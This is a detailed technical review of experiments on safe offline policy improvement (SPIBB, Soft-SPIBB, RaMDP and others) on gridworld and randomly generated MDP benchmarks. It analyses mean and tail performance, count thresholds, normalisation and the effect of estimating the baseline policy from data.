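In the gridworld that Laroche and colleagues used in 2019, an agent starts in the bottom left cell of a 5×5 grid and has to reach the top right one. In each cell it chooses up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 75%, in the opposite direction with probability 5%, and to each side with probability 10%. If it runs into the outer wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0.

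The discount factor is 0.95, and the optimal policy has a return of 0.6, equivalent to always reaching the goal on the 11th move (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The shortest route takes eight moves, and slips add about three more under the optimal policy. The baseline has a return of 0.4, equivalent to always arriving on the 19th move.

Laroche and colleagues tested Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB against Basic RL, HCPI, Robust MDP and RaMDP, using the best setting they had found for each competitor. They used the baseline policy to generate datasets of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories.

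### Results

Laroche and colleagues published the results as graphs and heat maps, with no table of values, so readers can see how the methods rank but not their exact scores. Anyone who needs the scores can rerun the experiment with the code that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes provide in *Implementation of Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*.

| Method | Mean return | 1%-CVaR |
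|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | above the baseline, far from the optimum, and not always better with more data | below the baseline, at times even on very large datasets |
| HCPI | more cautious than Basic RL on small datasets, slightly better on large ones | close to safe |
| Robust MDP | worse than Basic RL | too low to appear on the graph |
| RaMDP (κ = 0.003) | among the best two | below the baseline on small datasets |
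| Π_b-SPIBB | a little behind the best two | a little behind Π≤b-SPIBB |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | among the best two | above the baseline at every size |

The 1%-CVaR of Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline at every dataset size, so fewer than 1% of its runs at any size did worse than the baseline. RaMDP had about the same mean return, but its worst runs on small datasets were catastrophic, so SPIBB's advantage over RaMDP on this task is safety.

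Robust MDP's curve for the worst 1% of its runs is missing from the graph, but the slides of the 2019 conference talk give an upper bound. In the slides, Laroche and colleagues plot returns from 0.25 to 0.60, so these runs must average less than 0.25, which is below −0.75 on the normalised scale. The lowest possible score is −2, for a policy that never reaches the goal.

HCPI can return the baseline when the learned policy tests badly, which removes some of Basic RL's worst failures. But it can only choose among eleven mixtures of the two policies, so it cannot correct the learned policy in one cell and leave the rest unchanged. It performed best when it required only 10% confidence in the lower bound.

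### Why more data did not make Basic RL safe

The agent acts in 24 cells of the grid, so there are 96 state-action pairs. A baseline trajectory lasts at least 19 moves on average, so 10,000 trajectories contain at least 190,000 moves. If the baseline spread these moves evenly, each pair would appear about 2,000 times, and Basic RL would have little trouble.

The baseline visits state-action pairs very unevenly. In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues ran a similar baseline for 12 million trajectories and printed the order of magnitude of each pair's count on a map of the grid. Twenty-seven pairs appear around 10 million times each, or roughly once per trajectory, and 14 appear around 10,000 times each, or roughly once per thousand trajectories. Others appear only a few times or never.

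If an action occurs λ times per trajectory on average, the probability that it occurs exactly once in n trajectories is approximately nλe^(−nλ). This probability peaks at 37% when n = 1/λ. An action that the baseline takes once per thousand trajectories is therefore most likely to appear exactly once when the dataset has a thousand trajectories. With 10,000 trajectories, it will appear around 10 times, but even rarer actions will have appeared for the first time.

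A single observation can badly mislead Basic RL. Suppose the baseline has chosen "left" only once in the cell to the left of the goal. There is a 5% chance that this move went right instead and reached the goal. If it did, "left" always reaches the goal in the estimated model, whereas "right" does so about 75% of the time. Basic RL therefore chooses "left", but in the true MDP this reaches the goal on only 5% of attempts. On most of the others, the agent steps back and has to return.

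If 20 pairs have a count of 1, the probability that at least one shows a reversal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sideways slips add to the problem, because an agent that chooses "left" goes up with probability 10%, which also brings it closer to the goal. A single trial of "left" or "down" therefore looks like progress 15% of the time, and the probability of at least one false success among 20 such pairs is 96%. If each pair has a count of 2, the probability that at least one shows two false successes is still 37%.

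How much a mistake lowers the return depends on where it occurs. An agent that chooses "left" at the start mostly runs into the wall until a slip moves it away. If the policy were optimal everywhere else, its return could still be as high as 0.47, which is better than the baseline.

This also explains why Basic RL can get worse with more data. In the 2018 experiment, the reward was 100 for reaching the goal and -10 for hitting a wall. Basic RL had a better average return with 10 trajectories than with 1,000. The number of wall-directed actions that appeared exactly once in the dataset was highest at around 1,000 trajectories. With 10 trajectories, those actions are mostly missing from the dataset, and Basic RL does not take actions that never appear in it.

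SPIBB avoids the mistake because a count of 1 or 2 is below its threshold.

### Robust MDP and the well-sampled centre

Robust MDP learned policies that stay in the middle of the grid instead of heading for the goal. Laroche and colleagues explain that the dataset contains the most transitions there, so the algorithm can predict with near certainty that staying gives a reward of 0. Some cells near the goal have barely sampled transitions, and in the worst plausible model these lead somewhere bad. Staying in the middle therefore has the better worst-case return, which is what Robust MDP maximises.

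The set of plausible models stays wide even for well-sampled actions. At δ = 0.1 the error function is about 7.1/√N on this grid, so after 1,000 observations of an action, the worst model can still move 11% of that action's transition probability to other cells. Laroche and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.05 to 1 and found little difference. Raising δ across that range shrinks the error by only 6%, because δ appears inside a logarithm alongside 2²⁵.

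### RaMDP's narrow working range

Laroche and colleagues plotted results for RaMDP with κ from 0.001 to 0.005, and only 0.003 worked well. RaMDP behaved like Basic RL at 0.002 and below, and it avoided the goal at 0.004 and above, as Robust MDP did.

The penalty formula alone cannot explain that upper limit. Any action in the dataset has a count of at least 1, so the penalties add up to at most 20κ. At κ = 0.004 that is 0.08, too little to cancel a return of around 0.6. Reaching the goal also ends the penalties. In a January 2018 draft, Laroche and colleagues warned that large penalties can make it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, and on this grid an episode ends only at the goal.

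The cause may be the treatment of pairs with a count of 0, for which κ/√N is infinite. Laroche and colleagues do not describe how they handled these pairs. No action is ever recorded in the goal cell, because the episode is over. If the program starts every count at 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero and applies the penalty in the goal cell too, that cell has a value of −κ/√0.00001 = −316κ. After discounting, reaching it is then worth 1 − 300κ instead of 1.

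That would produce all three kinds of behaviour. Away from the walls, an action that seems always to move towards the goal looks about 2% better than the best real action. RaMDP avoids that action if its penalty is larger than the apparent gain. The table gives the gain for a cell where the optimal return is 0.6 times the value of the goal.

| κ | Net value of reaching the goal | Apparent gain from a false success | Penalty at a count of 1 | Observed behaviour |
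|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.002 | like Basic RL |
| 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | works well |
| 0.004 | −0.20 | none | 0.004 | avoids the goal |

If this conjecture is right, the narrow range comes from a detail of the program. With no penalty in the goal cell, κ could be several times larger before RaMDP's penalties made the goal not worth reaching. The good result at 0.003 would also be partly an accident, since that value is just below 1/300 (about 0.0033), where the goal becomes worthless.

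### The count threshold

Laroche and colleagues varied the SPIBB threshold N∧ from 5 to 100 and drew heat maps of the 1%-CVaR. Π≤b-SPIBB was safe throughout, and Π_b-SPIBB fell slightly short only at low thresholds with just 10 trajectories. SPIBB therefore worked over a twentyfold range of N∧, whereas RaMDP failed when its parameter κ changed by a third.

A threshold as low as 5 can work here because a bad action rarely looks good after five trials. An action that leads away from the goal would have to move towards it in roughly all five trials to look better than the action that is actually best, which has a probability of 0.15⁵, or less than one in ten thousand. Five observations might not be enough on a problem with noisier moves or rewards.

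SPIBB improves less on the baseline when the threshold N∧ is higher. Ten trajectories contain a few hundred moves, so hardly any state-action pair reaches a count of 100, and with N∧ = 100 SPIBB returns a policy very close to the baseline. At N∧ = 20, both versions were safe at every dataset size and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

The 2018 workshop version includes a variant, Π₀-SPIBB, that shows why SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities. Π₀-SPIBB never takes a poorly sampled action unless every action in that state is poorly sampled. On the one-state example it would always take action 3, as R-MIN does. Laroche and colleagues tested it with a baseline designed to walk along the walls despite the wall penalty, so the better actions, which lead away from the walls, were rare in the data. Π₀-SPIBB was unsafe on very small datasets. At higher thresholds, it also removed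 the optimal actions at a certain dataset size, and its mean and worst-case performance dropped sharply. Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB did not have this problem, since neither has to remove an action just because it is rare.

### When a random policy collects the data

In a second 2019 experiment, Laroche and colleagues kept the grid and the baseline but collected the data with a uniformly random policy. The safety theorem for Π_b-SPIBB does not cover this case because it assumes that the data were collected with the baseline.

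Basic RL did much better on data collected by the random policy. Its mean no longer dipped as the dataset grew, and its 1%-CVaR was safe with 100 trajectories. The random policy chooses each action a quarter of the time in every cell, so no action is much rarer than the others in that cell. Its trajectories are also long, averaging about 107 moves.

The cells with the fewest visits are the two next to the goal. A random agent in either cell enters the goal with probability 1/4, so it visits the two cells four times in total, on average, before the episode ends, which is two visits per cell and half a trial per action. With 100 trajectories, even the least sampled state-action pairs therefore have an average count of 50. The baseline's data have no such minimum, even with 10,000 trajectories.

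Both SPIBB algorithms still clearly outperformed the competitors, but they were not completely safe when N∧ was at most 10 and there were at most 20 trajectories. At 10 and 20 trajectories, the least sampled state-action pairs have average counts of 5 and 10, and many of them therefore only just pass a threshold in that range. SPIBB then relies on a large number of weak estimates. In data from the baseline, most of the actions the baseline rarely takes would have stayed below the threshold.

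RaMDP no longer improved on Basic RL, because the four actions in a cell now had similar counts and so received similar penalties. Improving on the baseline was also harder for HCPI, probably because of its importance weights. Candidates close to the baseline have weights near 1 when the baseline collects the data, but even the baseline needs reweighting when a random policy does. A candidate with one fixed action per cell matches ten random choices in a row only about once in a million times. Robust MDP's 1%-CVaR was again too low to appear on the graph.

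Π_b-SPIBB also moved slightly ahead of Π≤b-SPIBB. When the baseline collects the data, Π≤b-SPIBB usually benefits from being free to drop poorly sampled actions, because an action is rare mainly when the baseline avoids it, and this baseline is better than random. In random data, a low count doesn't indicate whether an action is good. Π≤b-SPIBB then relies only on the unreliable estimate and sometimes removes an action that the baseline was right to take.

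## Randomly generated problems: what changes as the baseline gets better

The gridworld results come from one map and one baseline, so they could depend on either. In a second benchmark in 2019, Laroche and colleagues generated a new problem for every run and tested baselines at nine levels of quality, from η = 0.1 to η = 0.9. Nadjahi and colleagues used the same generator to test Soft-SPIBB later that year, and Scholl and colleagues used it to test more methods in 2022.

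### The generator

Each state has four actions, and each action can lead to four different states. The program *garnets.py*, from the code that Laroche and colleagues published, picks the four states at random and cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at three random points. The lengths of the four pieces are the transition probabilities. On average, the most likely next state has a probability of 0.52 and the least likely 0.06.

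Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.95. To choose the goal, the program computes the optimal return with each state except the start as the goal, then picks the state with the lowest return. This is roughly the state that is hardest to reach from the start. The code also skips any state for which the optimal return is 0.95⁵⁰ (about 0.08) or less, so the goal is never nearly unreachable. The paper does not mention this cut-off.

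The optimal return averaged 0.6, about the same as in the gridworld, and varied surprisingly little between problems, according to Laroche and colleagues.

The paper's main text gives 50 states for these problems, while the appendix gives 25 and adds that preliminary tests showed little sensitivity to the size. Nadjahi and colleagues used 50, as did Simão and colleagues. The difference affects how to read the horizontal axis of the plots, because a given number of trajectories provides about twice as many observations per state-action pair with 25 states as with 50. The calculations below use 50.

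### Baselines of a chosen quality

For each problem, Laroche and colleagues set a target return for the baseline:

ρ_b = η ρ* + (1 − η) ρ_u

where ρ_u is the return of the uniformly random policy. Many policies have that return, and the authors construct one in two steps.

The first step softens the optimal policy by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/T), where Q* is the action's value under optimal play and T is a temperature. The softened policy therefore makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Raising the temperature moves it from almost always choosing the best action toward choosing all four actions equally often. The program adjusts the temperature until the policy's return lies halfway between the target and the optimum.

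The second step adds mistakes without regard to how much each one lowers the return. The program picks a state at random, takes some probability away from the best action there, and repeats this until the return has dropped to the target. After enough repetitions, the best action in a state can become one of the less likely choices there.

The paper and the current code differ on how much probability each repetition moves. In the paper, each repetition moves 0.1 from the best action to one other action, chosen at random. The code multiplies the best action's probability by 0.9 and then rescales all four probabilities to sum to 1. Lowering the best action's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 takes four repetitions under the paper's rule and 21 under the code's. The paper's rule can raise an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.101 in one repetition, while 21 repetitions of the code's rule raise it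 only to about 0.005. Both versions end at the same return, but the code's version leaves more actions very rare, and these rare actions mislead Basic RL.

Laroche and colleagues do not report the random policy's average return. The examples below assume it is 0.1, which a random agent would earn if about one move in 180 reached the goal. If the optimal policy's return is 0.6, the baseline's return is 0.15 at η = 0.1 and 0.55 at η = 0.9.

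### Results with a bad baseline and a very good one

At η = 0.1, where the baseline is nearly random, Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest mean scores and were also the safest methods. Both SPIBB algorithms, with a count threshold of 10, were too cautious on small datasets and caught up on larger ones. On this evidence, there is no reason to use SPIBB with such a baseline.

At η = 0.9, Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean, followed by RaMDP and Π_b-SPIBB, with Basic RL close behind. The algorithms differed much more clearly in 1%-CVaR, where only the two SPIBB algorithms stayed near the baseline and all the others were unsafe.

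Simão and colleagues repeated the η = 0.9 test in 2019 and found the same pattern with the 1%-quantile. RaMDP and Basic RL again had high means, but their 1%-quantiles were far below that of a copy of the baseline estimated from how often each action appears in the data. A few very bad runs could have caused the low CVaR in the earlier test, but they could not have caused the low 1%-quantiles.

Robust MDP often ignored the goal, as it had in the gridworld. Nadjahi and colleagues left both Robust MDP and HCPI out of their discussion of the experiments at η = 0.9 because the two algorithms performed so poorly.

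### Why the good baseline is harder to learn from

Part of the reason is that a good baseline produces less data. The benchmark measures datasets in trajectories, and a bad baseline takes much longer to reach the goal. If the chance of reaching it were the same on every move, a return of 0.15 (η = 0.1) would correspond to about 114 moves per trajectory and a return of 0.55 (η = 0.9) to about 17. Ten trajectories would then contain about 1,140 moves at η = 0.1 and 170 at η = 0.9. With 49 states to act in and four actions in each, each state-action pair would appear nearly 6 times on average in the first case and less than once in the second.

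These averages also explain why SPIBB improves slowly at first when η = 0.1. With ten trajectories, the average count of 6 leaves most pairs below the threshold of 10, so the new policy stays close to the baseline. With 100 trajectories, the average is close to 60, and SPIBB can change the policy almost everywhere. Basic RL has no threshold, so it can change the policy even with ten trajectories, and a policy based on six observations per action is usually better than a nearly random one.

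The good baseline also mostly takes the best actions, so the others appear in the data only once or twice, or not at all. As in the gridworld, Basic RL then treats some lucky observations as typical, but here a single one can do more damage.

Suppose the best action at the start leads to a return of 0.6, and the estimated model gives this value correctly. A second action has a 1 in 16 chance of leading to a state close to the goal, with a value of 0.9. Otherwise, the agent is back at the start after five moves. Always choosing this action gives a return of only 0.19. But if the dataset contains only one trial of it, and that trial reached the state near the goal, the action's value in the estimated model is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. Basic RL therefore always takes it. The estimated values of nearby states are also too high, because those states lead back to the start, where this action is available.

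RaMDP barely helps here. With κ = 0.003, it subtracts 0.003 from the reward of an action with a count of 1, but it would have to subtract more than 0.25. A tiny penalty can be enough in the gridworld, because a slip there moves the agent by one cell and makes an action look only about 2% better than it should. This could be why RaMDP was much less safe on the random problems, a difference that led Laroche and colleagues to suspect that the gridworld favours RaMDP. Making κ much larger doesn't solve the problem, because Nadjahi and colleagues found that at 0.0035 and above RaMDP stopped heading for the goal on the random problems too.

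SPIBB leaves the second action at its baseline probability, which a good baseline keeps low.

### The heat maps and the count threshold

Laroche and colleagues also drew heat maps of the 1%-CVaR against dataset size and η. RaMDP falls below the baseline over a large area of its map, where the baseline is good or the dataset is small, while Π≤b-SPIBB does not fall below it anywhere. Nadjahi and colleagues drew a similar map for RaMDP using the worst 0.1% of runs, on data from a version of the problems with a second goal. RaMDP was unsafe in much the same region, with strong baselines and small datasets.

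However, the map for Π≤b-SPIBB depends on the algorithm's threshold, N∧. In another map, Laroche and colleagues fixed η at 0.9 and varied N∧. Π≤b-SPIBB was slightly unsafe at low thresholds. As the threshold rose, the red cells disappeared and some green ones remained, so the algorithm could still safely improve on a very good baseline.

In the gridworld, Π≤b-SPIBB was safe even with a threshold of 5. The invented shortcut above shows why the random problems may need a higher threshold. The table gives the probability that the shortcut looks better than the best action after a given number of trials.

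| Trials of the bad action | Lucky trials needed to mislead | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.24% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.01% |

Going from one trial to five only halves the risk, because two lucky trials out of five are still enough. In the gridworld, the comparable risk with five trials was below 0.01%, because nearly all of them had to be lucky. A problem can contain many such actions, so a risk of 3.4% for each could easily show up in the worst 1% of runs. A threshold of 10 or 20 removes most of this risk, but the algorithm then needs more data before it can change the policy.

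### Is a score of −0.5 still good?

Laroche and colleagues write that a normalised score of −0.5 "is still a good performance" in their 1%-CVaR results at η = 0.9. Under the assumed returns, the optimum (0.6) is 0.05 above the baseline (0.55), so a score of −0.5 is a return of 0.55 − 0.025 = 0.525. The agent loses less than 5% of the baseline's return, equivalent to reaching the goal about one move later.

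The loss depends little on the return assumed for the random policy. Assuming a return of 0.05 instead of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.028, and assuming 0.2 gives 0.020. The remark is therefore right for a single policy at η = 0.9.

It would be wrong for a weaker baseline, as the next table shows. A policy that never reaches the goal has a return of 0, which gives it the lowest possible score.

| η | Baseline's return | Return at a score of −0.5 | Random policy's score | Lowest possible score |
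|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | impossible | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.225 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.375 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.525 | −9.0 | −11 |

At η = 0.5, a score of −0.5 means losing more than a third of the baseline's return, but no policy can score that low at η = 0.1.

The remark is also less reassuring for a 1%-CVaR than for a single policy, because an average can hide a few very bad runs. A 1%-CVaR of −0.5 at η = 0.9 could come from one run in 2,200 that never reached the goal, with the rest of the worst 1% matching the baseline. SPIBB's constraint makes this less likely than with Basic RL.

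### Comparing tails across baselines

The policy misled by the false shortcut has a return of 0.19. It scores about −7 against the η = 0.9 baseline, which looks like a severe failure, but about +0.1 against the η = 0.1 baseline, which counts as a safe improvement. Some of the safety of Basic RL at η = 0.1 therefore comes from the baseline being easy to beat.

An operator with the better baseline (η = 0.9) can gain at most 0.05 but lose up to 0.55, so one run that never reaches the goal cancels the gains of eleven perfect runs. With the worse baseline (η = 0.1), the operator can gain up to 0.45 and lose at most 0.15, so one perfect run makes up for three that never reach the goal.

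Normalisation then exaggerates the difference. A policy that never reaches the goal loses 3.7 times as much return at η = 0.9 as at η = 0.1, but its score is 33 times as far below zero, because the denominator is proportional to 1 − η and is therefore one ninth as large. The smaller denominator also inflates gains, so a mean score of 0.5 is an improvement of 0.225 in return at η = 0.1 but only 0.025 at η = 0.9.

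Tail scores for different values of η are therefore comparable only after undoing the normalisation. Multiplying a score by 1 − η does this without any assumption about the random policy's return. It gives the gain or loss as a share of the difference in return between the random and optimal policies. On that scale, the lowest possible scores at the two ends of the table are −1.1 and −0.3 instead of −11 and −0.33.

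The correction works for the mean, the quantile and the CVaR because every run at a given η has the same factor. It does not change the sign of a score or the ranking of methods at any given η, so RaMDP's failures with good baselines remain.

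## Soft-SPIBB on random problems, with the baseline known and with it estimated

Soft-SPIBB should improve on the baseline sooner than SPIBB when data are scarce, because it can make small changes to actions below SPIBB's threshold. Nadjahi and colleagues tested this on the random problems in 2019. Simão and colleagues later tested both algorithms without giving them the baseline's action probabilities.

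### A second goal for the baseline to miss

Nadjahi and colleagues ran the benchmark more than 100,000 times, with the same nine levels of baseline quality as before and with eight dataset sizes, from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They tested the exact and approximate versions of Soft-SPIBB and their one-step variants, along with Π_b-SPIBB, Π≤b-SPIBB, Basic RL, RaMDP, HCPI and Robust MDP. The main plots use a count threshold of 10 for SPIBB and a budget of ε = 2 for Soft-SPIBB.

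They also added a second goal to each problem after constructing the baseline. This goal is another state picked at random, and reaching it ends the episode with a reward of 1. It is easier to reach than the original goal, which is the hardest state to reach. But the baseline still heads for the original goal and reaches the new one only by chance.

The second goal makes the strongest baselines weaker than their labelled η. Suppose it raises the optimal return from 0.6 to 0.75, the baseline's from 0.55 to 0.6 and the random policy's from 0.1 to 0.15. A baseline labelled η = 0.9 is then only three quarters of the way from random to optimal. A normalised score of −0.5 means a return 0.075 below the baseline's, instead of 0.025 below with one goal.

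Nadjahi and colleagues added the goal to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB but still safe. Scholl and colleagues made the same kind of change in 2022 because the generator derives the baseline from the optimal policy, so the baseline contains information about the solution that an ordinary one would lack. A new goal makes some of that information obsolete. Adding a goal favors methods that depart from the baseline, so the modified problems are not a neutral test of Soft-SPIBB against SPIBB.

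### Nine observations or ten

Suppose a state has two actions, and the baseline takes A 90% of the time and B 10%. The data contain A 100 times in this state, and B has the higher estimated value. The table gives the probability of B in the new policy. The probabilities use the error function for Q-values with δ = 1, the value Scholl and colleagues later chose for Approx-Soft-SPIBB. With this δ, the error on problems of this size is 3.46/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state.

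| Count of B | SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε = 2 | Exact-Soft-SPIBB, ε = 2 | Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A tenth observation reduces the standard error of B's estimated value by about 5%, but it makes SPIBB switch from leaving the baseline unchanged to always choosing B. The same observation makes Approx-Soft-SPIBB with ε = 2 raise B's probability by only 0.03.

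At ε = 2, the approximate version and SPIBB agree when B has never been tried and once its count reaches 10. Between those counts, the graded budget lets the policy use data that SPIBB ignores, and the difference is largest at a count of 9. At ε = 0.5, Soft-SPIBB departs further from the baseline than SPIBB does below the threshold, and less far above it.

Moderate counts are common for dataset sizes in the middle of the benchmark's range. If a trajectory of the η = 0.9 baseline lasts about 17 moves, as estimated earlier for problems with one goal, 100 trajectories give the average state-action pair a count of about 9. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 then still copies the baseline for many actions that the data describe fairly well.

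The table also shows the risk of trusting too little data. After a single observation of B, which may have been lucky, the approximate version at ε = 2 nearly quadruples B's probability. In states with more actions, several changes have to share the budget.

### Results with a strong baseline

The results at η = 0.9 are again plotted as curves without printed values. Nadjahi and colleagues left out error bars because, with so many runs, any visible difference is significant.

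| Method | Mean | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RL and RaMDP | highest | unsafe |
| Exact-Soft-SPIBB | slightly above the approximate version | slightly below the approximate version |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | clearly above SPIBB | clearly above SPIBB |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB, one step | falls behind the full version on large datasets | no safer than the full version |
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB | below Approx-Soft-SPIBB | safe, but below Approx-Soft-SPIBB |
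| HCPI and Robust MDP | poor | poor |

In the single-goal benchmark of Laroche and colleagues, Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean at η = 0.9. Here Basic RL and RaMDP outperformed it, probably because of the second goal. Once the data contain a route to the easier goal, a method that can ignore the baseline can take it immediately.

Simão and colleagues describe the result slightly more favorably, saying that the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB algorithms were the most reliable and tied with RaMDP for the highest average performance. Nadjahi and colleagues also reported that these algorithms were the most reliable, but the tie does not fit their η = 0.9 results, where they write that Basic RL and RaMDP "win the benchmark in mean". Scholl (2021), who re-examined the algorithm in the master's thesis *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, reads the same plot as showing RaMDP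 and Basic RL first, followed by the full Soft-SPIBB algorithms.

Soft-SPIBB had the better 1%-CVaR even though it is the bolder algorithm. One likely reason is that the 1%-CVaR measures the level of performance in the worst runs, so an improvement that occurs in almost every run raises it too. If Soft-SPIBB usually finds a way to the second goal sooner than SPIBB, its bad runs start from a higher level and can include some mistakes without falling below the baseline.

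Nadjahi and colleagues drew heat maps of the worst 0.1% of runs for both Approx-Soft-SPIBB and RaMDP, a stricter test than the 1%-CVaR. Approx-Soft-SPIBB was slightly unsafe at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories and safe everywhere else. RaMDP's map at η = 0.9 was almost entirely red, whatever the penalty. Approx-Soft-SPIBB was also easier to tune, as its results changed smoothly with ε. The best values of ε lay between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much safety the user would give up for a higher mean.

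However, the comparison with SPIBB depends partly on the threshold. Nadjahi and colleagues searched for the best N∧ on problems without the second goal, then used the result on problems with it. They chose 10 because it seemed the best compromise between mean and safety, and because Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both measures at that value. This makes the plot clearer, but it also means they chose the threshold knowing that it favoured their new algorithm. A lower threshold might have brought SPIBB's mean closer to Soft-SPIBB's but made SPIBB less safe.

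### Exact and approximate, one step and many

Exact-Soft-SPIBB finds the best policy that the budget allows, so its higher mean is unsurprising. The approximate algorithm, which Scholl sets out line by line, may explain why the exact version has a slightly worse tail. For each transfer of probability, the approximate version computes one limit for the action that loses probability and one for the action that gains it, allowing each to use at most half of the remaining budget. It then applies the smaller limit.

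The approximate version leaves budget unspent when one action is well sampled and the other is not. In the example with a count of 9 and ε = 0.5, the poorly sampled action B can gain only 0.22 in probability before it uses half the budget. Taking the same 0.22 from A uses much less than the other half, because A has a count of 100. The exact version would use the whole budget and move 0.33. For the same ε, the approximate version therefore changes the probabilities of rarely sampled actions less, which could account for its lower mean and better tail.

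The exact version also takes much longer to run. Nadjahi and colleagues timed the algorithms on a gridworld and found that the exact version's running time grew linearly with the number of actions. In theory, an improvement step of the approximate version takes a number of operations proportional to |S||A|², which is 800 on a random problem with 50 states and four actions. Every version also has to evaluate a policy, which takes a number of operations proportional to |S|³|A|³, or 8 million on the same problem. The approximate improvement step should therefore add little to the total. Nadjahi and colleagues concluded that the exact version's slightly higher mean was not worth the extra computation.

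Nadjahi and colleagues write that they solve the linear programs with the simplex algorithm, but Scholl found that their released code calls the default solver of a Python library, which at the time was an interior-point method. Both methods should find equally good solutions, so the difference affects the running times but has little effect on the scores.

The one-step versions are a compromise, made because the safety theorem requires the algorithm to stop after a single improvement step. Scholl explains that the first step favours actions that are good when the baseline makes all later decisions, as the theorem assumes. Later steps compare the new policy with the previous one, so this property can be lost.

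Stopping after one step limits what the algorithm can learn, even with unlimited data. Like Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the one-step version evaluates each action by the return from following the baseline afterwards, so it can miss improvements that require changing several decisions together. Further steps could find these improvements because they would evaluate the improved policy instead. This hardly matters with a few trajectories, because the budget rules out most changes, but as trajectories accumulate the full version keeps improving towards the optimum and the one-step version falls behind.

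The one-step version has stronger theoretical guarantees than the full version, but on these problems it was not measurably safer, and it performed worse on large datasets.

### When nobody knows the baseline

A log of a human expert's actions does not contain the probabilities that restricting methods need. Simão and colleagues therefore estimate the baseline from the same dataset, in a 2019 paper that they presented at a conference in May 2020:

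π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s) if N(s) > 0, and 1/|A| otherwise

N(s) is the number of decisions in state s in the data. If the baseline took the four actions 7, 2, 1 and 0 times in ten visits to a state, the estimate π̂_b for that state is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). In a state that never appears in the data, each action gets a probability of 0.25. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB then run as before, with π̂_b in place of the true baseline π_b.

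This also makes the comparison with RaMDP and Basic RL fairer, because every method now has to work from the dataset alone.

Simão and colleagues used the same eight dataset sizes as Nadjahi and colleagues. They describe problems with a single goal, so the η = 0.9 baseline really is close to optimal. They compared Π_b-SPIBB with N∧ = 7 and Approx-Soft-SPIBB with ε = 0.5, each with the true and the estimated baseline. They repeated the parameter search with estimated baselines, found no significant differences, and kept the same values. They did not include Π≤b-SPIBB, which had done better than Π_b-SPIBB in the single-goal benchmark.

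At η = 0.9, Π_b-SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both had slightly better mean performance with the estimated baseline than with the true one. This was despite the estimated baseline on its own performing slightly worse than the true baseline on small datasets.

Simão and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors in the estimated baseline. It takes the best action more often than the true baseline in some states and less often in others, and the algorithm can steer towards the states where it does so more often. Suppose two doors lead to two rooms, and in each room the baseline chooses equally often between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. If SPIBB has to copy the true baseline, it earns 0.5 whichever door it takes. Now suppose the estimated probability of the good action is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chances and independently in each room. At least one room has 0.7 in three cases out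 of four. If the data show which action is good, SPIBB takes the door to the better room and follows the estimated probabilities there, so it actually earns 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average.

Tail performance suffered on small datasets. With the fewest trajectories, SPIBB with an estimated baseline had a 1%-quantile close to that of the estimated baseline itself, which was significantly below the true baseline. By around 100 trajectories, the quantile was close to that of SPIBB with the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB followed the same pattern.

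A single state can show why estimating the baseline worsens the tail more than the mean. Suppose the baseline takes the right action 80% of the time, and the wrong action leaves the agent where it is. The baseline then needs 1.25 tries on average. If every recorded trajectory passes through this state once, the expected number of tries under the estimated baseline equals the average number in the record. This also averages 1.25 over many datasets, but in the worst 1% of them it is at least about 1.8 with ten trajectories per dataset and 1.4 with 100.

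Making the algorithm more cautious, by raising N∧ or lowering ε, cannot remove this loss. It brings the new policy closer to the estimated baseline, which may be far from the true one when the dataset is small. In the theorem of Simão and colleagues, estimating the baseline adds an error that only more trajectories can reduce. They point out that without this error, someone could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it and expect a guaranteed improvement on that policy.

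The ranking on safety survived the change. Even without knowing the baseline, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB remained more reliable than RaMDP and Basic RL.

The paper left out the results for a weak baseline, but Simão's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes them. At η = 0.1, all the algorithms reliably improved on the baseline. On small datasets, the 1%-quantiles of the estimated baseline and of SPIBB using that estimate were slightly below the true baseline. An operator with a nearly random baseline therefore has little reason to worry about estimating it.

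*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this estimate in its experiments, including the uniform choice in unvisited states, although its notation treats the baseline as known.

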